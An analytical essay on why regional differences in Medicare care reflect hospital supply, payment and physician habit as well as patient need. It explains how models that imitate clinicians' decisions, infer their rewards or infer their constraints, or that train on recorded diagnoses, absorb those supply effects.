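The most serious danger is a change in health that coincides with the move and is related to the choice of destination. If a man whose cancer has returned moves to Miami for its hospitals, he will receive more care, and the method will attribute the increase to Miami even though the cancer caused it. Enough such moves would make the method overestimate the effect of place.

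Some evidence suggests this is uncommon. In a national survey of older Americans, 31 percent of those who had moved between regions said they did so to be near their children, and 13 percent mentioned health problems or services. A slow decline in health would show up as a trend before the move, and that trend was small. A sudden illness would probably cause a burst of treatment that later faded, and the event study shows no such burst. Both checks could still miss a lasting deterioration that began in the year of the move.

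The model also assumes that patient and place effects add up in logs, which means that a region multiplies everyone's care by the same factor. If Miami instead doubled the care of the chronically ill and treated healthy people exactly as Minneapolis did, it would have no single place effect, and the 47 percent would be an average that might fit neither group. Care changed by similar amounts after upward and downward moves, which supports the assumption, and letting place effects differ by age group gave similar results. The assumption is probably a decent approximation for regional averages, but that doesn't justify applying it to one particular kind of patient.

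A third problem is that past supply can shape what patients ask for now. A woman who has lived for forty years among doctors who order a scan every year may keep asking for scans after she moves to Minneapolis, and the method counts her requests as a patient effect. Movers' care did not keep drifting towards the local norm, as it would have if such habits wore off within a few years. But everybody in the sample was at least 65, and Finkelstein and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out habits formed much earlier in life.

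### Why place is broader than supply

Place includes capacity, payment and local medical custom, but also anything else that changes when a patient moves, such as the advice of new neighbours or the skill of the local surgeons. If surgeons in one region are better at an operation, patients there can expect to gain more from it, so a higher rate of surgery may reflect need, even though it counts as an effect of place.

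Local medicine also adapts to local illness. Finkelstein and colleagues found larger place effects in regions with more hospital beds per person, more cardiologists who favoured aggressive care for dying patients, and sicker residents. But a newcomer with a mild complaint has the same hospitals and doctors as everyone else, so supply may drive her admission even if the region built the beds because its residents were sicker.

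The patient share also differs from need because it includes preferences, which count as need when patients understand their options but may be based on misinformation. Differences in health seem to explain 22 to 37 percent of the gap between high-use and low-use regions, after correcting for the tendency of high-use regions to record more diagnoses.

These results bear on a long dispute about the Dartmouth maps. According to *Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Bernstein, Reschovsky and White, 2015), a major early conclusion of this research was that some areas provide care much more efficiently than others. Fisher (2009) wrote that regional differences in Medicare spending were "almost entirely explained" by the amount of care that similar patients received. Critics replied that high-spending regions had higher prices and more poor people. Skinner and Fisher (2010) answered that adjusting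 for prices reduced the variation only modestly, except in New York City. Differences between patients were harder to dismiss, and in 2014 the economist Louise Sheiner argued that they might explain most or all of the variation.

The movers design is well suited to this disagreement because a poor patient usually stays poor after moving, and one with unrecorded diabetes still has it. Both strong positions seem wrong given the results, because regional populations were less alike than the Dartmouth researchers had supposed, but the same person's care changed abruptly when they moved to another region.

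### Doctors who move

The place share still combines the effects of doctors and other local factors. In *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (2024), Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues separated the two by also following doctors who moved. They used Medicare claims from 1998 to 2013, with about 650,000 patients and 75,000 doctors who changed region.

Their model has two steps. First, the number of different doctors a patient sees in a year depends on her own demand and on local conditions, such as how far away the doctors are. Then the amount of care each doctor provides depends on the patient, the doctor and the surroundings. Doctors who move show how much of their way of practicing they take with them. The records of patients who see several doctors in one region also show how differently those doctors treat the same person.

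When doctors moved to a new region, the care they gave per patient shifted about 40 percent of the way to that region's norm, so much of the difference seemed to come from the doctors themselves. In the full model, patients account for 46 percent of the gap between regions above and below the median, close to the earlier estimate. Doctors account for 35 percent and the practice environment (hospitals, equipment, organisation and local norms) for 13 percent. The remaining 6 percent comes from how patients and doctors find each other, for instance if doctors who give more care attract more patients in some regions than in others.

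Of the 35 percent attributed to doctors, 20 points come from differences in how doctors of the same specialty practise. These differences come closest to habit, although they may also reflect skill. The other 15 points come from the mix of specialties, since regions with many specialists and few family doctors tend to provide more care. The model includes this mix under doctors, but it partly reflects capacity.

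The split between doctors and their environment is less certain than the split between patients and everything else. If a family doctor refers many patients to specialists, those patients see more doctors, and the model assigns the increase to the environment. Assigning all such effects to doctors would raise their share to 68 percent, which Badinski and colleagues treat as an upper bound. In an October 2023 version of the paper, they described doctors as, conservatively, three times as important as other supply factors. The April 2024 revision keeps the finding that doctors explain at least a third of the variation.

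Cardiologists are an exception, in that personal practice explained little of the regional variation among them and the environment explained more. This agrees with Molitor's finding that cardiologists who move to a new region soon practise much like their new colleagues. A cardiologist cannot do many catheterisations without a catheterisation laboratory, whereas a family doctor can order tests almost anywhere.

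### Does more care bring better health?

None of this shows whether the additional care helps patients in Miami. The best-known attempt to find out is *The Implications of Regional Variations in Medicare Spending*, a pair of papers published in 2003 by Elliott Fisher of Dartmouth and his colleagues. They sorted regions into five groups by how much Medicare spent on people in their last six months of life, as a measure of how intensively each region treated its patients. They then followed patients hospitalized with a hip fracture, a heart attack or bowel cancer, whose recorded characteristics were similar in all five groups.

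According to *End-of-life cohorts from the Dartmouth Institute*, patients in the high-spending regions received 60 percent more care, mostly in hospital and from specialists. They did not live longer, function better, report greater satisfaction or get more of the recommended preventive care. Fisher said in WESA's *Medicare More May Not Be Better* (2003) that the care these patients received was not better.

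Researchers later cited such findings as evidence that Medicare could spend 20 to 30 percent less without harming anyone. In *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care*, Doyle, Graves and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the comparison makes extra care look less useful than it is if sicker patients get more of it and the records miss some of their illness, because those patients were already more likely to die.

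The researchers therefore used ambulance assignment, which sent similar patients to different hospitals. Where several companies serve one area, dispatchers often assign calls in rotation or send whichever ambulance is free, and the companies favour different hospitals. In the neighbourhood around Bellevue Hospital in New York, fire-department ambulances took 61 percent of their patients to Bellevue, while private ambulances took 25 percent. The company that answers a call is an instrument, the statistical term for something that changes the treatment a patient gets and, ideally, affects the outcome in no other way.

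Doyle and colleagues applied this to 351,701 Medicare patients on their first hospital stay, all with conditions that cannot wait. They chose diagnoses with about two-sevenths of admissions at the weekend, the share expected if nobody could choose the day. For each patient, they calculated how much Medicare spent on hospital care for the other people carried by the same ambulance company, and they compared patients from the same zip code. They also adjusted for the distance travelled and the treatment given on the way, since ambulance crews can affect survival themselves.

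Based on their recorded characteristics, 33.3 percent of patients whose ambulances usually went to expensive hospitals were predicted to die within a year, the same as for patients whose ambulances usually went to cheap ones. The actual figures were 36.2 percent for the first group and 38.0 percent for the second. Few patients went to a different kind of hospital because of the ambulance, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than this difference. Doyle and colleagues estimate that going to a hospital that spends about $1,800 more per patient (one standard deviation) lowers the risk of dying within a year by 3.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6 points. An ordinary comparison of hospitals in the same data suggests a benefit only about a tenth as large.

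A second comparison, between people living on either side of ambulance-district borders in New York State, also found lower mortality at costlier hospitals, by 2.1 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in hospital cost. The national estimate implies a cost of roughly $80,000 for each additional person who survived at least a year, which is within the range that health economists usually consider worth paying.

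It is less clear how the expensive hospitals saved these patients. In a 2012 version of the paper, Doyle and colleagues linked much of the benefit to the number of procedures, and found signs of diminishing returns. But a hospital that performs many procedures may also have better nurses or faster diagnosis, and an ambulance that takes a patient to a different hospital changes all of these at once.

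### How both findings can be right

The two studies measured different kinds of care. Fisher's high-spending regions provided more of almost everything that Medicare pays for, including repeated specialist visits and long hospital stays. The ambulance study covers only hospital treatment at the start of an emergency, and much regional spending comes later. *Regional variation in length of stay for stroke inpatient rehabilitation* reports that post-acute care, such as nursing facilities and help at home after a hospital stay, has accounted for over three-quarters of the regional variation in traditional Medicare spending since 2010. Intensive treatment in the first hours of a heart attack could save lives even if a third week in a nursing facility adds nothing. Doyle and colleagues warn against applying their result to chronic illness, where Wennberg found most of his supply-sensitive care.

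Regional averages can also hide benefits and harms that cancel out. Doyle and colleagues draw on an explanation by the economists Amitabh Chandra and Douglas Staiger that doctors get better at whatever their region does often. Imagine 100 heart-attack patients in each of two regions, half of them better suited to surgery and half to drugs. The region that favours surgery saves 45 of the first half and 40 of the second, and the region that favours drugs saves 40 and 45. Both save 85, so surgery looks like a waste of money. But if the surgical region gave up surgery, more of its patients would die, because its doctors are less practised with drugs.

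Unrecorded illness may be hiding some benefit too. Joseph Doyle had earlier studied people who fell ill while visiting Florida. He reasoned that tourists at similar destinations would be more alike than residents of different areas, and would have little influence on how local hospitals practised. Visitors to higher-spending areas were substantially less likely to die. This is evidence against taking Fisher's result as proof that regional spending does no good, though Doyle's study also concerns only sudden illness.

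The ambulance study has the more convincing comparison, but Fisher's study covers far more of the care patients receive. The extra care in high-spending regions probably includes some that saves lives and much that does not, and neither study can distinguish the two for individual patients.

### What this means for training data

Suppose a developer trains a model on records from both Miami and Minneapolis. The results for movers rule out treating every decision as a response to need. But subtracting each region's average would treat the whole regional difference as waste, when patients account for nearly half of the typical gap. That correction would make a sicker population look overtreated, and a model trained on the adjusted records could learn to give those patients too little care.

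A fixed discount would not work either, because the patient share varies so much between services. Two models trained on the same hospital's records, one to predict emergency visits and the other to predict test orders, could differ greatly in how much of the place effect they learn. The share may also differ for younger patients. *Geographical Variation in Health Spending Across the US Among Privately Insured Individuals* found only a low correlation between a region's Medicare spending and its spending on privately insured people.

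Correcting perfectly for region would still leave most of the differences between records. In the data of Finkelstein and colleagues, the standard deviation of yearly care was about $10,000 across individual patients but $779 across regional averages. Region therefore explains less than 1 percent of the variance between patients. Much of the rest comes from illness and chance, but it also includes supply effects that a regional average hides, such as when two doctors in one clinic have different habits or when staff on two shifts order different numbers of tests.

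A supply-driven decision is not necessarily a mistake. In the ambulance study, some emergency patients got more intensive treatment because of which company answered the call, and they were more likely to be alive a year later. A developer who removed all such care from the training data as waste would teach the model to withhold it.

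## What does a system that imitates these decisions learn?

A system trained to match clinicians' choices learns how often they chose each treatment for patients with a given record. That frequency reflects the treatment's benefit only to the extent that the clinicians' choices did, and it also reflects supply.

### Two objectives

Weisenthal writes two possible objectives in the same notation. *X* is what the record contains about a patient, *T* is the treatment, and a policy *π* gives the probability of each treatment for each kind of patient. The first objective is to

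choose *π* to maximise E[*U*(*T*, *X*)]

Here *U* is how good the result is for the patient, by the patient's own values, and E is the average over all patients if clinicians followed *π*. This average concerns what a treatment would cause, as a randomised trial would measure it, and not how people fared who happened to get it. The second objective, imitation, is to

choose *π* to minimise *D*(*π*, *π*₀)

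where *π*₀ is the policy that the recorded clinicians followed and *D* measures how far apart two policies are. In practice, the developer trains the model to give the recorded choices the highest possible probability.

The second objective does not include the patient's benefit, *U*. Suppose the database recorded a death for every patient who recovered after the decision, and a recovery for every patient who died. The imitating policy would stay the same, because its training doesn't use outcomes, but the policy with the highest expected benefit would probably change a great deal.

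If the clinicians' choices depended partly on circumstances *S* that the record leaves out, such as free beds, the closest possible imitation is an average over those circumstances:

*π*(*t* | *x*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *x*) *π*₀(*t* | *x*, *s*)

Suppose a department admits patients like the man with heart failure whenever the ward has a free bed, which is on 60 percent of evenings. The imitator will give him a 0.6 probability of admission. That number is the share of evenings with a free bed, though a reader might take it for moderate confidence that he belongs on the ward.

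Weisenthal also describes a compromise that maximises benefit minus a penalty for departing from past practice. This puts *U* back in the objective, but somebody then has to estimate it.

### The doctor's threshold

What the imitator copies depends on how doctors decide. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, model a doctor who must decide whether to test a patient for a blocked heart artery. If one leaves out the test's errors and the cost of treatment, the best rule for society is to test when

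*bG* > *c*

where *b* is the probability of a blockage, *G* is the average health gained by testing someone who has one, and *c* is the cost of the test. The doctor instead tests when

*hG* > *c* − *ν*

The doctor may misjudge the risk, so *h* replaces *b*. The doctor may also gain personally from testing, for example through a fee, and this private gain *ν* lowers the threshold.

Their model has no term for capacity. Adding one, *κ*, gives a rule that also covers the full ward:

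*hG* > *c* − *ν* + *κ*

The doctor acts if the believed benefit exceeds the cost, minus the doctor's private gain from acting, plus the value of the bed to the next patient who might use it. That value is close to zero when the ward is half empty and high when one bed is left.

Habit has no term of its own because the other terms can account for it. Avoiding awkward questions from colleagues is a private gain, while a sincere but exaggerated belief in an operation raises *h* or *G*.

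The table applies the rule to five imaginary patients. The cost of admission is 6 in every case, and all the quantities are in the same arbitrary units.

| Situation | True benefit | Believed benefit | Private gain | Price of capacity | Threshold | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit, quiet ward | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Admitted |
| Modest benefit, fee per admission | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Admitted |
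| Modest benefit, overestimated | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Admitted |
| Large benefit, fee, busy ward | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Admitted |
| Large benefit, busy ward | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 9 | Sent home |

The first four patients are all recorded as admitted, although for two of them the benefit was less than the cost of admission. The fifth went home despite standing to gain as much as the first.

Even from thousands of decisions, a system can learn only roughly where the threshold lies, and not why it lies there. Every decision would be the same if the private gain and the price of capacity both rose by the same amount. The decisions would also be the same if the expert, instead of receiving a fee worth 2, overestimated every patient's gain by 2.

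Mullainathan and Obermeyer do draw one distinction from their version of the rule. A private gain can only lower the threshold, so doctors who judge risk accurately might test too many people but would never leave someone untested who ought to have the test. If a hospital does both, some of its doctors must be misjudging risk. With capacity in the rule, this no longer follows, because an accurate doctor may test freely on a quiet day and turn away a high-risk patient on a busy one. (Their own study of heart-attack testing has other evidence that doctors overlooked the risk.)

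### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients whose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Admission helps only patients above 0.7, so 300 patients at each hospital would benefit. Hospital A, which has plenty of beds and earns a fee for each admission, admits everyone above 0.4, or 600 people. Hospital B, which is short of beds, admits everyone above 0.8, or 200 people.

A developer pools the records and trains a model with severity as its only input. Both hospitals sent home everyone below 0.4, so the model gives those patients a score of 0. Both admitted everyone above 0.8, so those patients score 1. Between 0.4 and 0.8, A admitted everyone and B admitted no one, so every patient in this band scores 0.5.

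The score does not change at 0.7, where admission starts to help. A patient at 0.45, who would not benefit from admission, gets the same score as a patient at 0.75, who would. Any rule based on this score must therefore treat everyone in the band alike.

The score in the band depends on the share of records each contributor supplies, even when the patients and the effects of treatment stay the same. If A is the busier contributor and supplies three quarters of the records, the score rises to 0.75. A majority rule, which admits anyone with a score above one half, then admits 600 patients per 1,000, although only 300 benefit. If B supplies three quarters instead, the score falls to 0.25, and the same rule admits 200 and leaves out 100 people who would have benefited.

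The model in this example still learns from the doctors to make the right decision for everybody below 0.4 and everybody above 0.8 (600 of every 1,000 patients). Imitation can also correct some of the doctors' errors. When there are many hospitals, the majority rule admits patients above the median threshold, with each hospital weighted by the number of records it supplies. If thresholds were scattered evenly around 0.7, the median would be about right, and the model would do better than most of the hospitals it copied.

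That requires the influences on doctors to cancel out. Personal quirks may well cancel out, since some doctors are cautious and others are bold. The effect of payment usually doesn't, because a national insurer that pays for each admission pushes every hospital's threshold for admission in the same direction. The hospitals that supply the most records may also be the ones with the most beds.

A developer might try to improve the model by adding each patient's hospital as an input. The model can then reproduce both hospitals' thresholds exactly, scoring a patient at 0.75 as 1 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B, but it still has no information about where benefit begins.

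A postcode can have almost the same effect, though it looks more like a fact about the patient. Suppose that 90 percent of patients from the northern district go to A and the rest to B, and that these proportions are reversed for the southern district. In the band between 0.4 and 0.8, northern patients score 0.9 and southern patients 0.1. Two equally ill people who would benefit equally get very different recommendations because of where they live. An insurer's name works the same way if some insurers pay for each admission and others pay a fixed sum.

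### Why the usual checks find nothing wrong

Developers normally test a model on records held out from training. The table shows how three policies would do on such records if three quarters of them came from A.

| Policy | Agreement with recorded decisions | Patients for whom the decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator that sees severity only | 90% | 70% |
| Imitator that sees severity and hospital | 100% | 75% |
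| Admit everyone above 0.7 | 75% | 100% |

A developer who ranked policies by held-out accuracy would put the correct one last. The held-out records come from the same two hospitals as the training data, so they contain the same supply-driven decisions, and any departure from those decisions counts as an error.

More data would not help either. With 100 patients in the band, the model's estimate of the score might fall anywhere between about 0.67 and 0.83, while with a million it would lie within about 0.001 of 0.75. The additional records give a more precise estimate of A's share of the data, which is not what the developer wanted to know.

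Testing the model at a third hospital is more informative, but it can still mislead. Suppose the new hospital admits exactly the patients who benefit. The severity-only imitator would agree with its decisions only 70 percent of the time. The developer would see that the hospitals differ, but couldn't tell from the records which was right. The obvious response is to retrain the model on the new hospital's decisions, which would help in this case but do harm if the new hospital were like A.

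*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a forum essay, describes the general problem. A model with wrong assumptions may predict observable quantities well but can break down quickly when used to infer an unrecorded quantity, such as a person's values.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that this happens whenever developers predict behaviour but want to know the mental state behind it. The name refers to working backwards from the behaviour to the mental state. The paper compares developers to a submarine commander who knows only how long each sonar pulse takes to return. She can convert those times into distances because physicists know how sound travels through water. Developers often treat behavioural data as if no such conversion were necessary.

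Kleinberg and colleagues' main medical example is a model that reads X-rays. Its developers usually lack a physical measurement of the disease, so they train it on what radiologists wrote. But radiologists may make as many as 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. After several normal X-rays in a row, some may start to feel that an abnormal one is due. A model that predicts what the radiologist will write learns these errors too. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers of such models typically do not even record how long the radiologist had been working.

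They also imagine training a robot umpire on the decisions of baseball umpires. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires actually call is shorter, wider and roughly oval, so the robot would learn the oval. Anyone can compare that oval with the rule book, but no rule book for heart failure gives the 0.7.

As a remedy, they propose modelling how the mental state produces the behaviour, for instance by comparing hasty choices with considered ones. They acknowledge that the methods mostly do not exist yet, but think even an imperfect correction would be useful.

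For supply-driven decisions, however, finding out what the doctor really thought would solve only part of the problem. It might reveal that the doctor at hospital B wanted to admit the patient at 0.75 but had no bed. It would not correct the decisions of a surgeon whose considered opinion is the local custom, because he, unlike the tired radiologist, is already applying his own expertise.

### Inferring the goal

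Another approach is to infer the doctors' goal from their decisions and train the system to pursue it. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this inference and expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. If the method recovered the doctors' real goal, the system could pursue it in hospitals with different numbers of beds, perhaps better than the doctors did.

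The method needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. In the standard version, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the probability that the expert follows a course of action *ξ* is

*P*(*ξ*) = e^*R*(*ξ*) / *Z*

where *R* is the total reward of that course and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Experts usually do what serves their goal, and a mistake becomes less likely the more it costs. The developer then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

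So the procedure still scores a candidate goal by its resemblance to past practice. With a single choice between admission and home, the formula reduces to

*R*(admit) − *R*(home) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of similar patients whom the doctors admitted. In the pooled records with three quarters from hospital A, *p* is 0.75 for every patient between 0.4 and 0.8. The method therefore infers that each of them gains ln 3, or about 1.1 units, from admission, including those who gain nothing. It has taken the imitator's score and relabelled it as a value.

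A better assumption about how doctors decide might seem to be the answer, since they have fees, habits and full wards as well as goals. But if the developer has to infer both the goal and the way of deciding, the data no longer settle either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in a general form. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the policy:

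*p*(*R*) = *π*

For any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces *π* regardless of the reward.

Hospital A's rule of admitting patients above 0.4 fits many descriptions of what the hospital wants. It may want nothing and follow the rule mechanically. Its only goal may be to admit patients above 0.4, which it does perfectly. It may want to turn those patients away and admit the rest, and fail every time. Or it may want patients to get well, while its fees lead it to admit too many of them. All four predict the same decisions for all 1,000 patients.

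Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits the hospital's behaviour contains enough information to work out the hospital's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the first three descriptions, so those are always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length. The sensible description has to specify how strongly the fees distort decisions, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point informally and call it a conjecture.

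Observing an agent in more situations does not necessarily make its goals clearer. Seeing a perfectly rational agent act in enough different environments removes some of the ambiguity about its goals, but when an agent may be irrational in unknown ways, each new decision can again result from either a goal or an error.

A natural objection is that nobody thinks hospital A is trying to harm its patients and failing. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few of them might be enough.

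We can safely assume that doctors mostly want to help their patients, which rules out the absurd descriptions but leaves at least three that matter for training. Admission may help patients above 0.4. The doctors may wrongly believe that it does. Or they may know that benefit starts at 0.7 and admit patients between 0.4 and 0.7 because the hospital has beds to fill and admission does them little harm.

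### Options the doctor did not have

A full ward leads the system to a further error, even when the doctor's goals and reasoning are faultless. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a system is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive, brightly packaged peanuts and buys them. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper packet will infer that he likes bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

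In medicine, a doctor may send a patient home because no bed is available. If the system assumes that a bed was available, it treats the discharge as a decision against admission, and so as evidence that the patient was better off at home. It then learns to send home the patients who fell ill when the ward was full.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people and robots moving around a grid that contained lava. In one experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so it badly misjudged what the person wanted and performed poorly.

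Most mistakes about the options did much less damage. In experiments with randomly chosen sets of options, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot's beliefs rarely changed enough to alter its best plan. The largest losses came when the person lacked the best option and each side also had options that the other did not. If a full ward is the only problem, the case is milder, because the system only assumes one option that the doctor didn't have. But doctors also have options that the record may not show, such as calling a colleague who can visit the patient tomorrow.

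### Inferring the limits

If bed shortages restrict what doctors can do, a developer might use inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which aims to infer the restriction separately from the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with an expert who crosses a grid to reach a target. The system first plans the shortest route. If the expert took a detour, the system infers that the region the expert avoided is off limits and plans again, repeating this until its route matches the expert's.

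The system can interpret the detour only because it already knows that the expert wanted the shortest route. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of goals and constraints can produce the same behaviour, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known. The mathematics shows why. In the usual formulation, an agent under a constraint behaves as if it were maximising

*r* − *λc*

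where *r* is the reward, *c* is how much an action uses up of whatever is limited, and *λ* is the price of using it. This is the same kind of term as the price of capacity in the doctor's threshold. Behaviour depends on the difference between *r* and *λc*, and one can calculate the second only if one has the first.

In medicine, *r* would have to be how much each patient gains from each treatment. A developer who knew that would already have a measure of need and would have little reason to look for one in doctors' decisions.

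In practice, developers supply a stand-in for the reward. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) does this for mechanical ventilation and for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It takes a reward based on the patient's condition from earlier research and infers safety limits from doctors' recorded treatment. An earlier system for sepsis recommended very high doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, 7.44 percent of the time, compared with 2.27 percent for physicians, and abrupt changes in dose 21 percent of the time, compared with 2.45 percent. With the inferred limits, the probability of each fell to zero.

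Doctors probably avoid enormous doses because the doses are dangerous, so inferring a safety limit from their behaviour is reasonable here. But the method cannot distinguish danger from shortage. If doctors rarely used a treatment because it required a nurse they did not have, the system could learn to treat it as unsafe.

Fang and colleagues' main measure of success also favours past practice. They selected equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, found the half whose actual doses were closest to the system's recommendations, and calculated how many of that half had survived. A high survival rate is supposed to mean that the policy is close to the best one. But sicker patients generally get higher doses and are more likely to die. If a system recommended low doses to everyone, its recommendations would be close to the doses survivors received, and it might score well even if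 low doses would have killed some of the other patients.

The inferred limits also tend to be too strict. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that these methods typically forbid everything the expert did not do. Their solution is to watch experts pursue different goals under the same constraint, such as one person making toast and another washing up, both without breaking plates.

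Kim and colleagues prove that enough tasks can identify the constraint exactly, under a condition they call strong. The number of different expert policies must equal the number of situations multiplied by the number of actions, the goal of each policy must be known, and the constraint must have held the expert back in each. Ten grades of severity and two possible actions would require 20 policies, and real patients differ in far more than ten ways. They consider exact recovery unrealistic for most problems, and aim instead for a system that performs at least as well as the expert and is about as safe. That target is sensible for a kitchen robot, but it makes the expert's behaviour the standard of safety.

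*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) raises the possibility that its method learns false constraints that make experts' poor decisions look optimal.

Suppose a developer somehow knew that admission helps only above 0.7 and applied such a method to hospital A. Doctors there admitted patients at 0.5 who would have done as well at home, at lower cost, so the method would infer that sending them home was forbidden. At hospital B, it would infer that admitting a patient at 0.75 was forbidden, and a reader could think the reason was medical when it was a shortage of beds.

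### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be anything. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether modest assumptions about people would remove most of the resulting ambiguity. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This alone is not enough, because someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal and always fails. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's goal in some of the tasks.

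They then simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, had them navigate a grid, and trained a neural network to learn each agent's way of planning along with its goals. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks might reduce that harm, so the experiment is weak evidence against the approach in general.

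The assumptions themselves are a more lasting problem for hospital records. If a doctor's threshold depends on how many beds are free, their decisions about similar patients will look inconsistent unless the record includes bed availability. Assuming that doctors are close to optimal also means assuming that most supply-driven decisions were right, which is the point in question.

A developer can learn little about how supply influences doctors' decisions from cases where the right answer is clear, because supply has least influence there. Almost everyone agrees that a patient with a broken hip should go into hospital, and the Dartmouth maps showed that hip-fracture admissions do not follow the supply of beds. A developer who learned how doctors decide from hip fractures and applied the result to heart failure would therefore still know little about how supply affects heart-failure admissions.

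An assumption can be useful without being exactly true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred goal becomes wrong. They think nobody will ever remove all the ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, but they cite experiments in which more realistic models of behaviour led to smaller errors in the inferred goal. A model that included fees and empty beds would presumably do better than one that treated every departure from the patient's interest as random noise.

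The most convincing success comes from using outcomes as well as decisions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) examines when one can show that a judge, doctor or manager makes systematic prediction errors. This is impossible without further assumptions, because if every recorded characteristic may affect a judge's preferences, or if the people she detained might have done anything had she released them, some combination of preferences and private information will justify any pattern of decisions.

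Two restrictions make a test possible. First, the researcher assumes that certain characteristics matter to the judge only because of what they predict. For example, a judge might be prejudiced about race but care about a defendant's record only as a sign of whether he will return to court. Second, the researcher needs limits on how detained defendants would have behaved if released. New York City assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released provide information about similar defendants whom strict judges detained.

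Rambachan then looks for judges who released defendants who were more likely to miss their court date than others of the same race whom they detained. No preferences that satisfy the assumption can explain such decisions. At least 20 percent of the judges in the 2008–2013 data made systematic mistakes of this kind.

So plausible assumptions can restore some identification, but here they identify only misranking. Hospital A admits everyone above 0.4 and hospital B everyone above 0.8, so neither sends home a sicker patient while admitting a healthier one, and both would pass the test. Their doctors could be predicting perfectly and still be using thresholds that depend on fees and beds. Finding out that the right threshold is 0.7 would require knowing how much patients on either side of it gained from admission, as well as whether the doctors ranked them correctly.

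## Are recorded diagnoses, costs and outcomes free of the problem?

A developer who distrusts doctors' decisions as labels can train a model on something else in the record, such as whether the patient had a stroke, what the year's care cost, or whether the patient survived. Capacity, payment and habit can still affect labels like these, even though they look more like facts about the patient. A stroke, for example, appears in the record only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor looks for it. The same factors affect the model's inputs, because most of what a hospital knows about a patient comes from earlier care. In *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use*, Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) ask whether data that clinics record mainly to manage individual patients are fit for other purposes.

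Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, gives the example of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. A physiologist would define it by the blocked artery, but a developer has to choose a variable, perhaps the level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) or a pattern on a heart tracing. Both exist only for patients who were tested.

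### Stroke and sinusitis

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, trained a model to predict strokes among emergency-department patients from their medical histories. Two of its six strongest predictors, an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, were unsurprising. The other four were accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and acute sinusitis, and the last two are not thought to cause strokes.

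Their explanation is that the model predicted diagnoses of stroke, not damage to the brain from a lack of blood. A stroke gets recorded only if the patient notices the symptoms and comes in, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders a scan, and somebody enters the result. People who see a doctor about a blocked nose or go for cancer screening use a lot of care, so their strokes are more likely to be recorded.

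Suppose that 2 percent of patients have a stroke, regardless of how much care they use. Doctors diagnose 90 percent of the strokes in heavy users of care and 60 percent of those in light users, so the recorded rates are 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size, and that 30 percent of heavy users and 10 percent of light users have sinusitis on record. Patients with recorded sinusitis will then have a recorded stroke rate of 1.65 percent, and patients without it a rate of 1.46 percent. The model correctly learns that recorded sinusitis predicts a stroke diagnosis, even though sinusitis has nothing to do with having a stroke.

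The inputs and the label both depend on patients using care, so the association would hold up in any held-out records from the same hospital. It could also grow if the department used the scores to decide whom to scan. The department would then scan fewer light users of care and record fewer of their strokes, and a model retrained on the new records would score them even lower. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms can magnify errors in human judgement as well as reproduce them. The "moral hazard" in their title is the economists' term for insured people tending to use more care because they do not pay its full price.

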